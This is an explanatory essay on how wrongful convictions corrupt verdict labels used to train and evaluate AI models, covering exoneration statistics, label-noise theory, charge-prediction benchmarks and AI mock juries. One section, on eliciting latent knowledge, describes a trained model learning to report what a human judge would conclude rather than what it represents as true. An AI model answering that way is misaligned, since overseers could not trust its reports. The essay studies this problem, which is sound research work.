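Berube and colleagues find five of the six factors in the case of Frederick Clay, all except a false confession by Clay himself. In November 1979 someone shot Jeffrey Boyajian, a Boston cab driver. The witnesses could estimate the attackers' heights but could not pick anyone from the photographs police showed them. A hypnotist then worked with two of them, telling them to zoom in on their memories as if on film. One identified Clay straight after his session. The other identified him after police promised to move his family to a different neighborhood. A third witness had told police that two other men confessed to the crime. Officers threatened her with arrest and the loss of her children, and she testified instead that Clay had confessed. Clay's lawyer had the police reports of her first interview but did not follow them up.

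To see which factors tend to occur together, they applied latent class analysis to 2,880 exonerations. The method assumes that the cases belong to a small number of hidden classes and that, within a class, each factor occurs independently of the others. If a share $\pi_k$ of cases belongs to class $k$, and a case in that class has factor $j$ with probability $\theta_{jk}$, the probability of a given pattern of factors is

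$$P(x_1,\dots,x_6) = \sum_{k} \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{6} \theta_{jk}^{x_j}(1-\theta_{jk})^{1-x_j}$$

where $x_j$ is 1 if factor $j$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all cases belong to a class where misconduct and perjury each occur 90% of the time, and the other half to a class where each occurs 10% of the time. Each factor then occurs in half of all cases. If they were unrelated, both would occur together in 25% of cases, but the two classes produce 41%. The software works backward from such overlaps to the classes that best explain them.

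Four classes fitted the data well. The names are the researchers' own.

| Class | Share of exonerations | Typical factors | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional Errors | 32% | Perjury and official misconduct, little else | 49% of federal cases, 47% of no-crime exonerations |
| Investigative Corruption | 30% | Official misconduct and perjury, with the highest rate of false confessions | 48% of homicides, 42% of juveniles |
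| Witness Mistakes | 19% | Mistaken identification, little else | 25% of Black and 11% of white people exonerated |
| Failures to Investigate | 19% | Low rates of most factors, but the most misleading forensic evidence | 69% of misdemeanors, 44% of cases with guilty pleas |

Kostyszyn, Wiedemann and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis in *A Computational Decision-Tree Approach to Inform Post-Conviction Intake Decisions*, when the Registry had 3,284 cases, and got nearly the same four classes. Most of the cases were the same, so this was more a check on stability than an independent test. In both studies, four classes scored only slightly better than five on the main measure of fit.

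Kostyszyn and colleagues then left out the six factors and tried to predict each case's class from other fields, such as whether a codefendant had confessed or who had worked on the exoneration. Their decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits, agreed with the latent class analysis on about 74% of 819 test cases. Half of the disagreements were between Investigative Corruption and Intentional Errors, which are hard to separate because both combine perjury with misconduct. The result suggests that the ordinary details of a case carry some information about the type of error. But every case in the data was an exoneration, so the tree did not learn to tell false convictions from true ones.

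The name Failures to Investigate may also mislead, because nobody measured how well those cases were investigated. Cases in this class have few recorded factors, and they include a large share of the guilty pleas and misdemeanors. A brief plea hearing leaves the Registry very little to code, so some of these cases may have had as much misconduct or perjury as cases in the other classes.

### Why shares among exonerations are not risks

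False confessions appear in 12% of the Registry's exonerations. That figure is based only on cases that went wrong, so it doesn't measure how often confessions are false or imply that a conviction with a confession is especially doubtful.

Suppose that 400 of 10,000 convicted people are innocent and that 48 of the 400, or 12%, falsely confessed. If 4,000 of the 10,000 confessed, then 1.2% of the convictions with a confession are false, compared with 5.9% of those without one. If only 600 confessed, the figures are 8% and 3.7%. The 12% alone therefore does not show whether a label backed by a confession is more or less reliable than average. That also depends on how many correct convictions involved a confession, and registries of exonerations do not include correct convictions.

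Published studies find false confessions in about 8% to 25% of known wrongful convictions. In *The Risk of False Confession Wrongful Convictions*, Mourtgos and Adams (2026) instead estimate how likely a police interrogation using a given lawful tactic is to coincide with a wrongful conviction based on a false confession. They put the probability at around 1%.

They use Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability. If $W$ is a wrongful conviction based on a false confession and $T$ is the use of the tactic, then

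$$P(W \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid W)\,P(W)}{P(T \mid W)\,P(W) + P(T \mid \text{not } W)\,(1 - P(W))}$$

They put the base rate $P(W)$ at about 1.29% and ran simulations over a range of values for the other terms. The median risk is 1.30% if police tactics caused all of these false confessions. It is 0.97% if the tactics caused three quarters of them and the rest were voluntary or protected someone else, and it is 0.65% if the tactics caused half.

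The main estimate is almost identical to the base rate that went into it, as happens whenever the formula treats the tactic as equally common in the wrongful convictions and in other cases. The default setting on the researchers' interactive page assumes that the tactic appears in half of each group, so learning that police used it doesn't change the estimated risk. If it appeared in 90% of the wrongful convictions and 20% of the other cases, the risk would be 5.6%. The 1% figure is therefore mostly an estimate of how common such convictions are, and it cannot show that a particular tactic is safe.

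The base rate is not obviously low either. If 12% of all false convictions involve false confessions, as in the Registry, then about 11% of all convictions would have to be false for 1.29% to be both false and based on a confession. That 11% is higher than most estimates of *f*, the share of convictions that are false. If false confessions instead figure in 25% of false convictions, as the Innocence Project reports for its DNA cases, *f* would have to be about 5%.

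Mourtgos and Adams also estimate a risk of 2.5% for interrogations that combine about six tactics, the average number in one observational study. But they calibrated that part of the model so that using six tactics carries roughly twice the risk of using one, so the result is more an assumption than a finding. Their criticism of the 8% to 25% figures holds even if one rejects their own estimate.

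### Innocent people who were convicted and innocent people who were not

The remedy for this problem is a comparison group. *Predicting Erroneous Convictions* (Gould, Carrano and colleagues, 2012) uses an unusual one, made up of 200 near misses in which an innocent defendant was acquitted or released before conviction. The researchers compared these with 260 false convictions. They applied a strict definition of innocence to both groups, coded the facts of each case and used logistic regression to find what distinguished the groups.

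Ten factors helped explain why an innocent defendant was convicted rather than released:

- the defendant was younger
- the defendant had a criminal record
- the state was more punitive
- the prosecution withheld evidence that would have helped the defense
- there was a forensic error
- the defense case was weak
- the prosecution case was weak
- a member of the defendant's family testified for the defense
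- a witness made an honest mistake in identifying the defendant
- someone who was not an eyewitness lied

False confessions, errors by criminal justice officials in general, and the effects of race occurred at statistically similar rates in both groups. Gould and colleagues infer that these factors make an innocent person more likely to be charged but, once charged, no more likely to be convicted.

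The first set of factors raises *a*, the rate at which innocent defendants are convicted, while the second raises *p*, the share of defendants who are innocent. Either can increase the number of wrong labels. This distinction also reconciles the finding on race with the Registry's large disparities. Much of what Gross and colleagues describe happens before trial, when police stop more Black people and white victims misidentify Black strangers. Courts that treated all innocent defendants alike would still convict more innocent Black people if more of them ended up in court.

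One of the ten factors is a weak prosecution case. The convicted group had weaker cases against them than the near misses did, which is surprising because weak evidence should protect an innocent defendant. The researchers attribute this to tunnel vision, in which police and prosecutors settle on a suspect early and then discount whatever does not fit. When the case is thin, they may fill the gaps with an unreliable witness, for example, instead of looking for someone else.

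The study includes no guilty people, so it can show which innocent defendants are likely to be convicted, but not which convictions are likely to be false. The ratio of 260 to 200 is not an estimate of *a* either, because it depends on how many cases of each kind the researchers could find. Near misses are harder to find than exonerations because quietly dropped charges seldom make the news, and the near misses on record may be those in which the truth came out dramatically.

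### What the text leaves out

A model that learns from criminal cases relies on written accounts of them, and in many false convictions those accounts lacked the evidence of innocence because officials had concealed it. Even a skilled reader of the trial record could not recover a police report that was left out of it. Prosecutors or police withheld evidence favorable to the defense in 63% of the murder exonerations that Gross and colleagues studied. They did so in 55 of the 97 exonerations of 2025, according to Levy's extract, which also lists witness tampering in 42 cases and perjury by an official in 30.

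False evidence also looks the same on paper as true evidence. In Minneapolis a man told police he was certain he had seen Sherman Townsend running from a house after a break-in, and a court convicted Townsend in 1998. The two later met in prison, where the witness admitted he was the burglar and had named Townsend to mislead the police. In Virginia a rape victim chose Marvin Anderson's color photograph from a set in which the others were black-and-white mug shots. A summary that records only that "a witness identified the defendant" would be accurate in both cases.

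In no-crime exonerations, the written record is wrong even about whether a crime occurred. There were 31 such exonerations in 2025. Patience Frazier pleaded guilty to manslaughter in Nevada after prosecutors accused her of inducing an abortion with drugs. A judge threw out the conviction in 2021, after experts testified that nobody could say there had been signs of life after birth and that no evidence linked her behavior to a stillbirth. A dataset built from her plea would still record a killing and a defendant who admitted to it.

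Most of the readable text comes from appeals, where the rules favor the verdict. When a convicted person argues that the evidence was too weak, American courts apply the test from *Jackson v. Virginia*, a 1979 U.S. Supreme Court decision. They view the evidence in the light most favorable to the prosecution and ask whether any rational juror could have found guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. If one witness saw the defendant at the scene and three others saw him somewhere else, the judges assume that the jury believed the first, and they may write simply that he was at the scene. This divides work sensibly between juries and appeal courts, but it turns disputed claims into statements of fact.

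In *Judging Innocence* (2008), the law professor Brandon Garrett studied the first 200 Americans whom DNA testing cleared after conviction. Courts had issued written decisions in 133 of their cases before the DNA results came in. In about half of those cases, the judges commented on the defendant's likely guilt, and in about a tenth they called the evidence overwhelming. Often they acknowledged an error at trial but held that it was harmless because the defendant was guilty anyway.

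Courts reversed 14% of the convictions in Garrett's DNA exoneration cases, about the same proportion as in comparable rape and murder cases without DNA exonerations. If appeal judges had been able to recognize innocence from the record, the rate should have been higher among the exonerees. A decision upholding a conviction therefore adds little to the reliability of a guilty label, and a judge's description of the evidence as overwhelming is weak support for that label. Garrett's cases are mostly rapes and murders from before routine DNA testing, when mistaken identification was the leading problem. The exact figures may not carry over to other crimes, but the way appeal courts retell the facts does.

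If a second jury hears the same flawed evidence, its verdict offers little protection against error and is not independent confirmation of the first. Juries in Pennsylvania convicted Subramanyam Vedam of the same murder in 1983 and again in 1988. He was cleared in October 2025, after his lawyers found material that undermined a key witness and mistakes in the state's analysis of the bullet wounds.

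Court opinions also stay on record after the convictions they uphold or cite are overturned. Henry McCollum and his half-brother Leon Brown, both intellectually disabled, confessed under police pressure to the 1983 rape and murder of an 11-year-old girl in North Carolina. In 1994 Justice Scalia cited her murder in *Callins v. Collins* to defend the death penalty, contrasting it with a quiet death by lethal injection. Twenty years later, courts cleared both men after DNA from a cigarette butt at the scene matched another man, who had raped and killed a teenager in the same county. Scalia's opinion is still published unchanged. In England, the Court of Appeal ruled against Peter Sullivan in 2021 and quashed his conviction in 2025, and both decisions remain on record. A collection that includes the first decision but not the second contains a confident account of the crime that attributes it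 to the wrong man.

Guilty pleas usually leave no written opinion, and the record may consist of a charge, a form and a sentence. People who build text datasets must therefore choose between appeal opinions, which are detailed but cover an unusual minority of cases and tend to favor the verdict, and plea records, which cover most convictions but contain almost nothing to check them against.

The text of a judgment can also reveal the outcome to a model that is meant to predict it. A court normally writes its judgment after it has decided, and it selects facts that explain the decision. Deleting the sentence that announces the outcome does not remove this leakage, because the choice of details remains, as do phrases such as "the defendant claimed" where a more sympathetic judge might have written "the defendant explained". Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on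 legal judgment prediction in *Legal Judgment Prediction: If You Are Going to Do It, Do It Right* (2023) and found that only about 7% of them really predicted court decisions. A common fault was to give the model text that did not exist until the court had decided.

Leakage creates a particular problem for false convictions. A model given the judgment against an innocent person is working from facts that a court arranged to support guilt, and its answer of "guilty" is then scored as correct. Its accuracy on such cases measures how well it identifies a court's conclusion from the court's own writing. Documents that existed before the verdict, such as the charge, the witness statements and the defense's reply, would be fairer inputs, but courts seldom publish them.

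## What a model that matched every conviction would have learned

A model scored against verdicts does best by predicting what the court decided, including its mistakes. In the invented table of 1,000 defendants, the courts convicted 810 of the 900 guilty people and 34 of the 100 innocent ones. A model that knew whether each defendant had committed the crime would disagree with the courts about those 34 people and the 90 guilty people they acquitted, so it would score 87.6%. A model that copied the courts would score 100%, but it would be right about whether the defendant committed the crime in only 87.6% of cases.

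A model that answers "guilty" to everything also matches every conviction. It agrees with 84.4% of the verdicts. Because nine in ten defendants in the table are guilty, it is correct 90% of the time, more often than the courts, but it labels all 100 innocent people guilty. On a dataset that contains only convictions, it would get a perfect score even though it can't distinguish guilty defendants from innocent ones.

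What a better model learns from verdicts depends on how the courts' errors are spread across cases.

### When the error rates are constant

Let $x$ be the case as described to the model, for example in a police report. Let $a(x)$ be the chance that a court convicts an innocent defendant whose case fits that description, and $b(x)$ the chance that it acquits a guilty one. Here "guilty" means that the defendant committed the crime. Then

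$$P(\text{convicted} \mid x) = P(\text{guilty} \mid x)\,(1 - b(x)) + P(\text{innocent} \mid x)\,a(x)$$

The first term covers convictions of guilty people, and the second covers convictions of innocent people. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) derive this relation for any yes-or-no label that is sometimes wrong, in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*. Given enough verdicts, a sufficiently flexible model learns the chance of conviction, which is the left side. Someone who wants to know about guilt needs the chance of guilt, which is the first factor on the right.

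If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every case, the formula becomes a straight line:

$$P(\text{convicted} \mid x) = a + (1 - a - b)\,P(\text{guilty} \mid x)$$

The line slopes upward as long as $a + b$ is below 1, which only requires courts to convict guilty people more often than innocent ones. A higher chance of guilt then means a higher chance of conviction, so a model trained on verdicts ranks cases correctly by their chance of guilt, even though 124 of its 1,000 labels are wrong. If $a + b$ equaled 1, courts would convict the innocent as often as the guilty and verdicts would carry no information about guilt, while if it were above 1, the ranking would be reversed.

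The table has $a$ = 0.34 and $b$ = 0.1. Applying those rates to every case gives:

| Chance that the defendant is guilty | Chance of conviction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 34% |
| 29% | 50% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 90% | 84% |
| 100% | 90% |

The model ranks defendants correctly but gets their probabilities of guilt wrong. If it outputs "guilty" whenever conviction is more likely than not, it will do so for anyone with more than about a 29% chance of guilt. If you knew both $a$ and $b$, you could convert the second column back into the first by subtracting $a$ and dividing by $1 - a - b$. Spencer's fragile estimates for jury trials were 25% for $a$ and 14% for $b$. Using them here would convert an 84.4% chance of conviction into a 97% chance of guilt, when the correct figure is 90%.

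The ranking can also stay the same despite some errors that vary from case to case. Menon and colleagues prove this for errors that are most common where the truth is most uncertain and become rarer as cases get clearer, provided the gap between the two error rates meets a further condition. In one experiment they flipped about 30% of the labels on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, mostly those hardest to tell apart. A method suited to this kind of noise still classified about 96% of the test images correctly. Errors in verdicts would do similarly little harm if courts made their mistakes mainly in close cases.

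### When the errors depend on the case

Many known false convictions did not look like close cases. The Chicago defendants on whom Sergeant Watts's officers planted drugs appeared to be caught in the act. The following numbers are invented, but they show what such cases do to the ranking:

| | Officer reports finding drugs on the defendant | Burglary with a disputed identification |
|---|---|---|
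| Share of defendants who are guilty | 70% | 90% |
| Innocent defendants convicted (*a*) | 95% | 20% |
| Guilty defendants acquitted (*b*) | 2% | 20% |
| All defendants convicted | 97% | 74% |

Three in ten of the drug defendants are innocent, because officers planted the drugs. Nearly all of these innocent defendants plead guilty, since they expect a court to believe the officer. In both columns $a + b$ is below 1, but a model trained on the verdicts rates the drug convictions as safer, even though the drug defendants are less likely to be guilty. More data would only reduce the uncertainty around its 97% estimate.

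A fuller description may not help either. Suppose the report names the arresting officer, and one officer plants drugs so often that only 40% of the people he arrests are guilty, compared with 99% for his colleagues. With the same *a* and *b*, courts convict 96% of the defendants he arrested and 98% of those his colleagues arrested. The name is strong evidence about guilt but barely changes the chance of conviction, so using it would barely help a model trained on verdicts to predict them.

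If the description also mentions that the defendant pleaded guilty, the verdict adds almost nothing. Courts convict practically everyone whose plea they accept, whether or not the person committed the crime, so $a$ is close to 1 and $b$ is close to 0. Since most American convictions come from guilty pleas, a model trained on them with the plea in the text would mostly learn that guilty pleas lead to convictions.

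### Predicting the court or reporting what happened

AI researchers call a general version of this problem "eliciting latent knowledge," which means getting a model to report what it has learned when people can't check the answer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) recounts a distinction that Christiano and colleagues drew in 2021. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents as true, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. For criminal cases, one can call these a truth reporter and a court predictor.

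A model that predicts verdicts and a model that reports the truth give the same answer on most cases. They agree whenever the court was right and the evidence is clear. They also agree when an innocent person's case reads exactly like a guilty person's, because a truth reporter that sees only the description has no basis for a different answer. High accuracy on such cases, however many there are, is no evidence about which of the two a model has learned to do.

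A model that reports the truth and a model that predicts the court's verdict give different answers when they can tell that the court probably made a mistake, either from the case description or from something they learned elsewhere. A language model may have read, for instance, that the arresting officer later went to prison for planting evidence. The truth reporter then answers "innocent", the label is "guilty", and training counts the answer as an error. So when verdicts are the only labels, training either cannot distinguish the two models or, on average, favors the court predictor. To favor the truth reporter, developers need some cases labeled from evidence other than the verdict, such as a later DNA result.

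Asking a model "What did the court decide?" and "Did the defendant do it?" separately is worthwhile, but if developers train it with the verdict as the answer to both, it can still learn to treat them as the same question.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define the problem mathematically, separating variables that people can observe from latent ones that they can't. They warn that a trained system may naturally learn to give answers that humans would judge to be true instead of honest ones. In a criminal case, the verdict is observable and guilt is latent.

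*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes a way around this. During training, developers tell the model how good the oversight behind each label was, and when they use the model, they ask for the answer an ideal evaluator would give. The idea could apply to verdicts, which come from procedures of very different quality. Developers could mark a three-minute plea hearing as weak oversight, a contested trial as stronger, and a conviction that DNA testing later confirmed as stronger still. But the model might only learn to imitate a more careful court. It would also have hardly any strongly checked cases to learn from for many crimes, including most drug possession.

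### Whether a strong model can outgrow wrong labels

A stronger model trained only on a weaker model's labels often ends up more accurate than the weaker model, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. A capable model trained on verdicts might likewise treat the occasional wrong one as noise and learn the underlying pattern. But according to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), the gain depends on how the weaker model's errors are structured as well as on how many there are. *Trust Functions* (2026) adds that the stronger models still do worse than models trained on correct labels.

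Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested which errors in the training data a model can be trained on and still favor the correct answer. He trained language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution compared with all the wrong ones it might have been trained on. A model that only reproduced the training data would score 50%.

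When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, a modest preference for the truth. The preference disappeared when one false rule produced all the wrong answers. In another test, a visible digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, so the model could learn to predict the error. The score fell to between 43% and 45% in models of up to about 3 billion parameters, although they still preferred the correct solution to the particular wrong answer in the training data. When solutions from the false rule outnumbered correct ones by three to two, a model preferred the false one in 72% of comparisons.

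Planted-drug convictions resemble the errors that these models failed to filter out. They follow a simple rule (if an officer reports finding drugs, the answer is "guilty"), and in the invented example the label is wrong for 95% of the innocent defendants. Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger, and in one case his models favored the truth over a false rule for reasons he could not explain. Scale alone might still correct systematic errors, but the experiments make that risky to assume.

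*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) found that models learning addition could recover from random wrong answers, but that biased errors in their own earlier output could do more harm than random errors at a similar accuracy. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows in a theoretical setting that training on biased labels does not converge on the truth, and that training on a mix of two biased sources generally doesn't either.

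*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) mentions law as a field where datasets may contain too many cases from particular jurisdictions or of particular types. It proposes retraining the model on the examples the model is most confident about. That would backfire for convictions based on planted drugs, because the model would be most confident about those cases.

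The best evidence for the optimistic reply comes from programs that identify which meaning of a word a sentence uses. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that frontier language models gained ten points as the wrong labels in the test data were corrected. Older systems trained on the traditional labels gained barely one point from the one set of corrections that was measured separately. The frontier models had apparently been right in many cases where the answer key was wrong. They had also learned English from far more than the traditional labels, much as a language model is trained on text about crime from sources other than court records.

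Nobody can settle who committed a burglary by rereading the judgment, as they could check a word's label by rereading the sentence. When a model's prediction differs from a verdict, the conviction may be false or the model may be wrong. Testing the model on other verdicts from the same courts won't show which. In an experiment reported in *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), models appeared to perform well with up to 25% of their labels wrong, because the validation data contained the same errors.

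### Charge predictors that ignore a missing element

The models that researchers have trained on verdicts mostly have a simpler problem, which is that their training data contains almost no acquittals. *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2022) studied five models that predicted charges from descriptions of Chinese cases, with accuracies between 82% and 91%. Under the theory that most Chinese judges use, a crime has four elements: a person who can be held responsible, a harmful act, a guilty state of mind, and an interest that the law protects. If any of these is missing, the defendant is not guilty.

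Law students marked which sentences in 685 cases described each element. The researchers then deleted all the sentences about one element and ran the models again. The models mostly predicted the same charge as before:

| Deleted element | Share of cases with an unchanged prediction |
|---|---|
| Person responsible | 77% to 92% |
| State of mind | 67% to 88% |
| Protected interest | 64% to 84% |
| Harmful act | 57% to 71% |

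In the last row, every model kept its charge in more than half of the cases, even without any description of what the defendant did.

The other rows are harder to interpret. A reader who sees no mention of a defendant's age will assume an adult, and will usually be right. In data where nearly every case ends in conviction, "guilty" also remains the best prediction of what the court did, however little the text contains. An and colleagues added 462 cases of innocent people to the training and test data, but these were a tiny fraction of the total. The models' answers were sensible as predictions of court decisions, but the test shows that the models had not learned to require proof of each element, which the presumption of innocence demands.

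The models also relied on familiar wording. Under Chinese law, carrying a weapon can turn a forcible seizure of property into robbery. BERT kept the original charge in 14.5% of cases when the researchers added that the defendant was armed with a knife, but in 88% when the weapon was a baton. These models are old and small by 2026 standards, and the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to current ones.

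### Teaching models to acquit

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Guilt*, built a benchmark called LJPIV to test whether models can return an innocent verdict. They took Chinese cases that had ended in conviction and had a language model rewrite half of them so that the defendant was no longer legally guilty. In one rewritten case, the defendant cut only 3 cubic meters of timber, less than the minimum of 10 for illegal logging. Other defendants acted in self-defense or were too young to be held responsible. Five legal annotators checked samples of the rewritten cases and corrected errors until they found no more.

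The best of three language models specialized in Chinese law predicted the right charge in 61.07% of the guilty cases but got none of the innocent ones right. Its overall accuracy was therefore about 31%. Training on LJPIV's examples improved accuracy a great deal, with two general 7-billion-parameter models reaching about 87% on new cases from the same source, but only 65% and 68% on cases from a second collection.

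The innocent answers in LJPIV come from applying the law to invented facts, so no court could have made a mistake about them. This makes the benchmark a cleaner test of legal reasoning than real verdicts are. For the same reason, it can't test whether a model notices that the stated facts may be false. For example, a case built on planted drugs would look like an ordinary guilty one.

Jeong and Lee then tested a model trained on LJPIV against their collection of 3,412 real South Korean judgments, of which 2,121 were acquittals and 1,291 were convictions. The model predicted "guilty" in 82.93% of the acquittals (its false guilty rate) and in only about half of the convictions, which is worse than random guessing. Jeong and Lee think it had learned to spot artificial signs of innocence in the rewritten cases. The change of country and legal system may have contributed too.

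Their own method, OBJECTION, needs no training. One language model plays both judge and defense lawyer. The judge decides whether the act fits the definition of the crime, the lawyer argues against that decision using only the stated facts, and the judge decides again. If the charge survives, they repeat the exchange for justifications such as self-defense, and then for whether the defendant was responsible.

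In one example, a 76-year-old man attacked the defendant with a knife. The defendant pinned him down with a knee on his neck for about ten minutes and called the police twice while doing so. The man died. The judge at first found the force excessive, but accepted self-defense after the lawyer pointed out that the man had kept struggling and threatening to kill the defendant.

With this method the false guilty rate fell to 16.69%. The comparison with 82.93% involves a differently trained model, but the same model without the lawyer had a rate of 84.49%, so the improvement is about as large either way. It came at a cost:

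| Qwen-2.5-7B on the Korean cases | Acquittals predicted as guilty | Convictions predicted as not guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Without the lawyer | 84.49% | 9.99% |
| With the lawyer | 16.69% | 31.29% |

The method made far fewer mistakes overall on this collection, in which 62% of the cases are acquittals, but it could make more on an ordinary docket. If only 100 of 1,000 defendants were acquitted and the error rates stayed the same, the total would rise from about 174 errors to 298. The lawyer reduces the number of errors only if acquittals make up more than about 24% of cases. Jeong and Lee accept more false acquittals, as criminal courts do, because they regard a false conviction as worse.

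In terms of the formula, the lawyer may mostly move the cut-off for a guilty answer without improving the ranking of cases. Jeong and Lee similarly say that in one of their tests the lawyer made verdicts "fairer rather than sharper". Many of the false acquittals did not result from persuasive arguments. Of the 404, 370 came at the first step, and in roughly 68% of those the model's final answer was "no" even though its reasoning had found the elements of the crime satisfied.

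The benefit also varied between models. With Llama-3.1-8B, the lawyer raised the false guilty rate on the Korean cases from 37% to 46%. Among small commercial models, it lowered the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 77% to 62% and hardly changed it for GPT-4.1 mini (60% to 58%). We can't infer from these results how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

The "innocent" defendants in these results were acquitted, but not necessarily innocent. In 1,464 of the 2,121 cases, the offense was not established, and courts commonly gave the standard reason "lack of proof of crime". Some of those defendants probably committed the offense, so some guilty predictions counted as errors may be factually correct. The descriptions also come from judgments that the courts wrote after deciding, so they may hint at the outcome.

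### AI jurors

The University of North Carolina School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a mock trial held at the school on October 24, 2025, with ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as the jury. The AI systems disagreed with a real court. The fictional defendant, a Black 17-year-old, was accused of helping another student rob a white 15-year-old at school. The victim testified that the defendant stood behind him with a menacing stare while the other student demanded money. The defendant testified that he knew nothing about a robbery.

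Law students argued the case live, and the organizers gave a transcript to the three systems, which then deliberated over several rounds. Claude's responses favored acquittal from the start. ChatGPT's leaned toward conviction at first and Grok's were undecided, but both switched to acquittal. All three systems found that the prosecution had not proved that the defendant shared the robber's intent.

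Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed the trial, had based it on a juvenile case in which he was the defense lawyer. The real judge convicted quickly, and the North Carolina Court of Appeals upheld the decision.

The experiment can't show whether the AI jurors corrected a human error or missed something the judge had seen, because nobody has an independent record of what the real teenager intended. The AI jurors only found the proof insufficient, which is compatible with guilt. They were also given a different case, with student actors as witnesses and facts adapted by someone who had argued for the defense. The judge watched real people testify, while the AI systems read text. There was also only one trial, and another set of students or another run of the same models might have led to a different verdict.

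Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher on the panel that discussed the trial, noticed that the models reported confidence of around 0.55 while calling themselves undecided. If that number meant a 55% chance of guilt, he said, they should have answered "not guilty", because the criminal standard requires far more. The models may therefore have reached an acceptable verdict without applying the standard of proof consistently.

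Larger simulations don't rely on one trial, but their cases still lack a true answer. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 language models play jurors in 500 invented American cases, which produced 432,000 decisions. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practicing lawyer checked that they were plausible and debatable. Each juror had a background and a political outlook, and each case had versions that varied the defendant and whether the defendant made a statement to the jury.

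On average, the most common verdict in a case accounted for only 64.5% of the simulated jurors' decisions, and just three of the 500 cases produced the same verdict every time. The jurors were generally harsher toward defendants whose backgrounds were the opposite of their own, and their political outlook also affected how severe their verdicts were. Statements by the defendant usually changed nothing, but for 15 of the 20 models they made the verdicts slightly harsher on average.

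Wu notes that many of these patterns match research on human juries. That is encouraging for a lawyer rehearsing a case, since a good simulation of a jury should include its biases, but it is a reason for caution if the aim is to find out what happened. The facts of each case stayed the same when the juror's politics changed, so at least some of the differing verdicts must have been wrong in law. Because the cases were invented and have no known correct verdicts, there is no way to tell which ones were wrong.

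### What a perfect match would reveal about moral judgment

A model that matched every conviction and every acquittal in a large, varied set of cases would have learned how accidents differ from attacks, which excuses courts accept, and how much evidence they usually require. These distinctions matter in ordinary moral judgment too. Matching the convictions alone would be much weaker evidence of this learning, since a model that always answers "guilty" can do it.

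A perfect score on real cases would also be suspicious. Judges and juries disagree about the same evidence, so no description written before the verdict could fully determine the outcome. A model that was never wrong probably found the verdict in the text or memorized the cases.

Even a legitimate perfect score would not show that the model could recognize an innocent person. The model would have matched the convictions of 34 innocent people in the table. It would also have matched Patience Frazier's manslaughter conviction, which a judge later threw out.

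We also couldn't tell from the score how the model weighs convicting an innocent person against acquitting a guilty one. A model can reproduce the verdicts reached under a high standard of proof without giving any weight to protecting the innocent, which is the reason for that standard. If someone later asked it to decide cases under a law that put less weight on protecting the innocent, we couldn't tell from its record of matching verdicts whether it would object.

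Some convictions are also poor guides to morality when the facts are not in dispute, because a court can correctly convict someone under an unjust law. If a model labels such a conviction wrong, the label may reflect a moral judgment rather than a legal mistake, but a benchmark that treats the verdict as the moral answer would score it as an error.

The score does not distinguish justified disagreements with verdicts from mistaken ones. Suppose one model matches every verdict in the table except the 34 false convictions, which it rejects because the evidence is unreliable. Another acquits 34 guilty people whom the courts convicted and matches every other verdict. Both models score 96.6%.

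## Correcting the labels with exoneration data

Registries of exonerations name thousands of people whose convictions were probably false, so anyone with a dataset of verdicts can look up those people and correct their labels. Matching the records is difficult because a registry lists people, while a dataset usually lists cases or documents. Even after these corrections, every undiscovered false conviction is still labeled "guilty". There are statistical methods for handling those errors, but they depend on facts about the courts that nobody has measured.

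### Linking a registry entry to a case

Matching starts with the name, but different people share names, and one person can have several convictions of which only one was false. A careful match also compares the state, the county, the crime and the year of conviction. (The exact date is less useful, since some of the dates in the National Registry of Exonerations are placeholders.)

Published datasets often lack these details. Ash and colleagues matched Wisconsin defendants across cases by first name, last name and date of birth, and they warn that this fails when someone changes their name. The version they released leaves out names, birth dates and the dates of case events, so an outsider can't find an exonerated person in it. Chinese courts must delete home addresses and identity card numbers from the judgments they put online, under rules quoted in *AR-BENCH* (2026), a test of whether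 models can find errors in judgments. These omissions are a sensible way to protect privacy, but they often mean that only people who hold the original court records can correct the labels.

The case files behind exonerations are also difficult to search, as Ibrahim, Dao and Shah (2024), in *Innocence Discovery Lab*, found. They had more than 300,000 pages from Innocence Project New Orleans and the National Registry of Exonerations, and they wanted an index of the police officers, prosecutors and laboratory staff in them. Their procedure has five steps:

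1. Give every file an identifier and a case number, because many of the file names are wrong or inconsistent.
2. Sort the pages into types, such as police reports and court transcripts, with an image classifier. A single file can contain more than a thousand pages of mixed documents.
3. Have a language model extract each officer's name, role and actions.
4. Merge the mentions that refer to the same person.
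5. Match each person to a database of about 100,000 Louisiana officers.

The article tests the extraction of names but only proposes the merging and matching. A simple search for titles followed by names found 52% of the officers' names in police reports and 43% in transcripts. It found "Detective Martin Sholtz" but missed John Ruiz, who appeared in the same sentence without a title. GPT-4, given the 20 most relevant passages of each document, found 84% of the names in reports and 92% in transcripts with the best settings. But 27 of the 61 names it returned from the transcripts were wrong. Each test covered only four or five files, and the models are now old. GPT-4 Turbo already scored higher when the article appeared.

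Merging mentions of the same person is harder to automate reliably. "Detective Tom Jones", "Det. Jones" and "Jones" may refer to the same person or to different people. Ibrahim and colleagues propose grouping mentions whose names and surrounding text are similar, then matching each group, rather than each mention, to the database.

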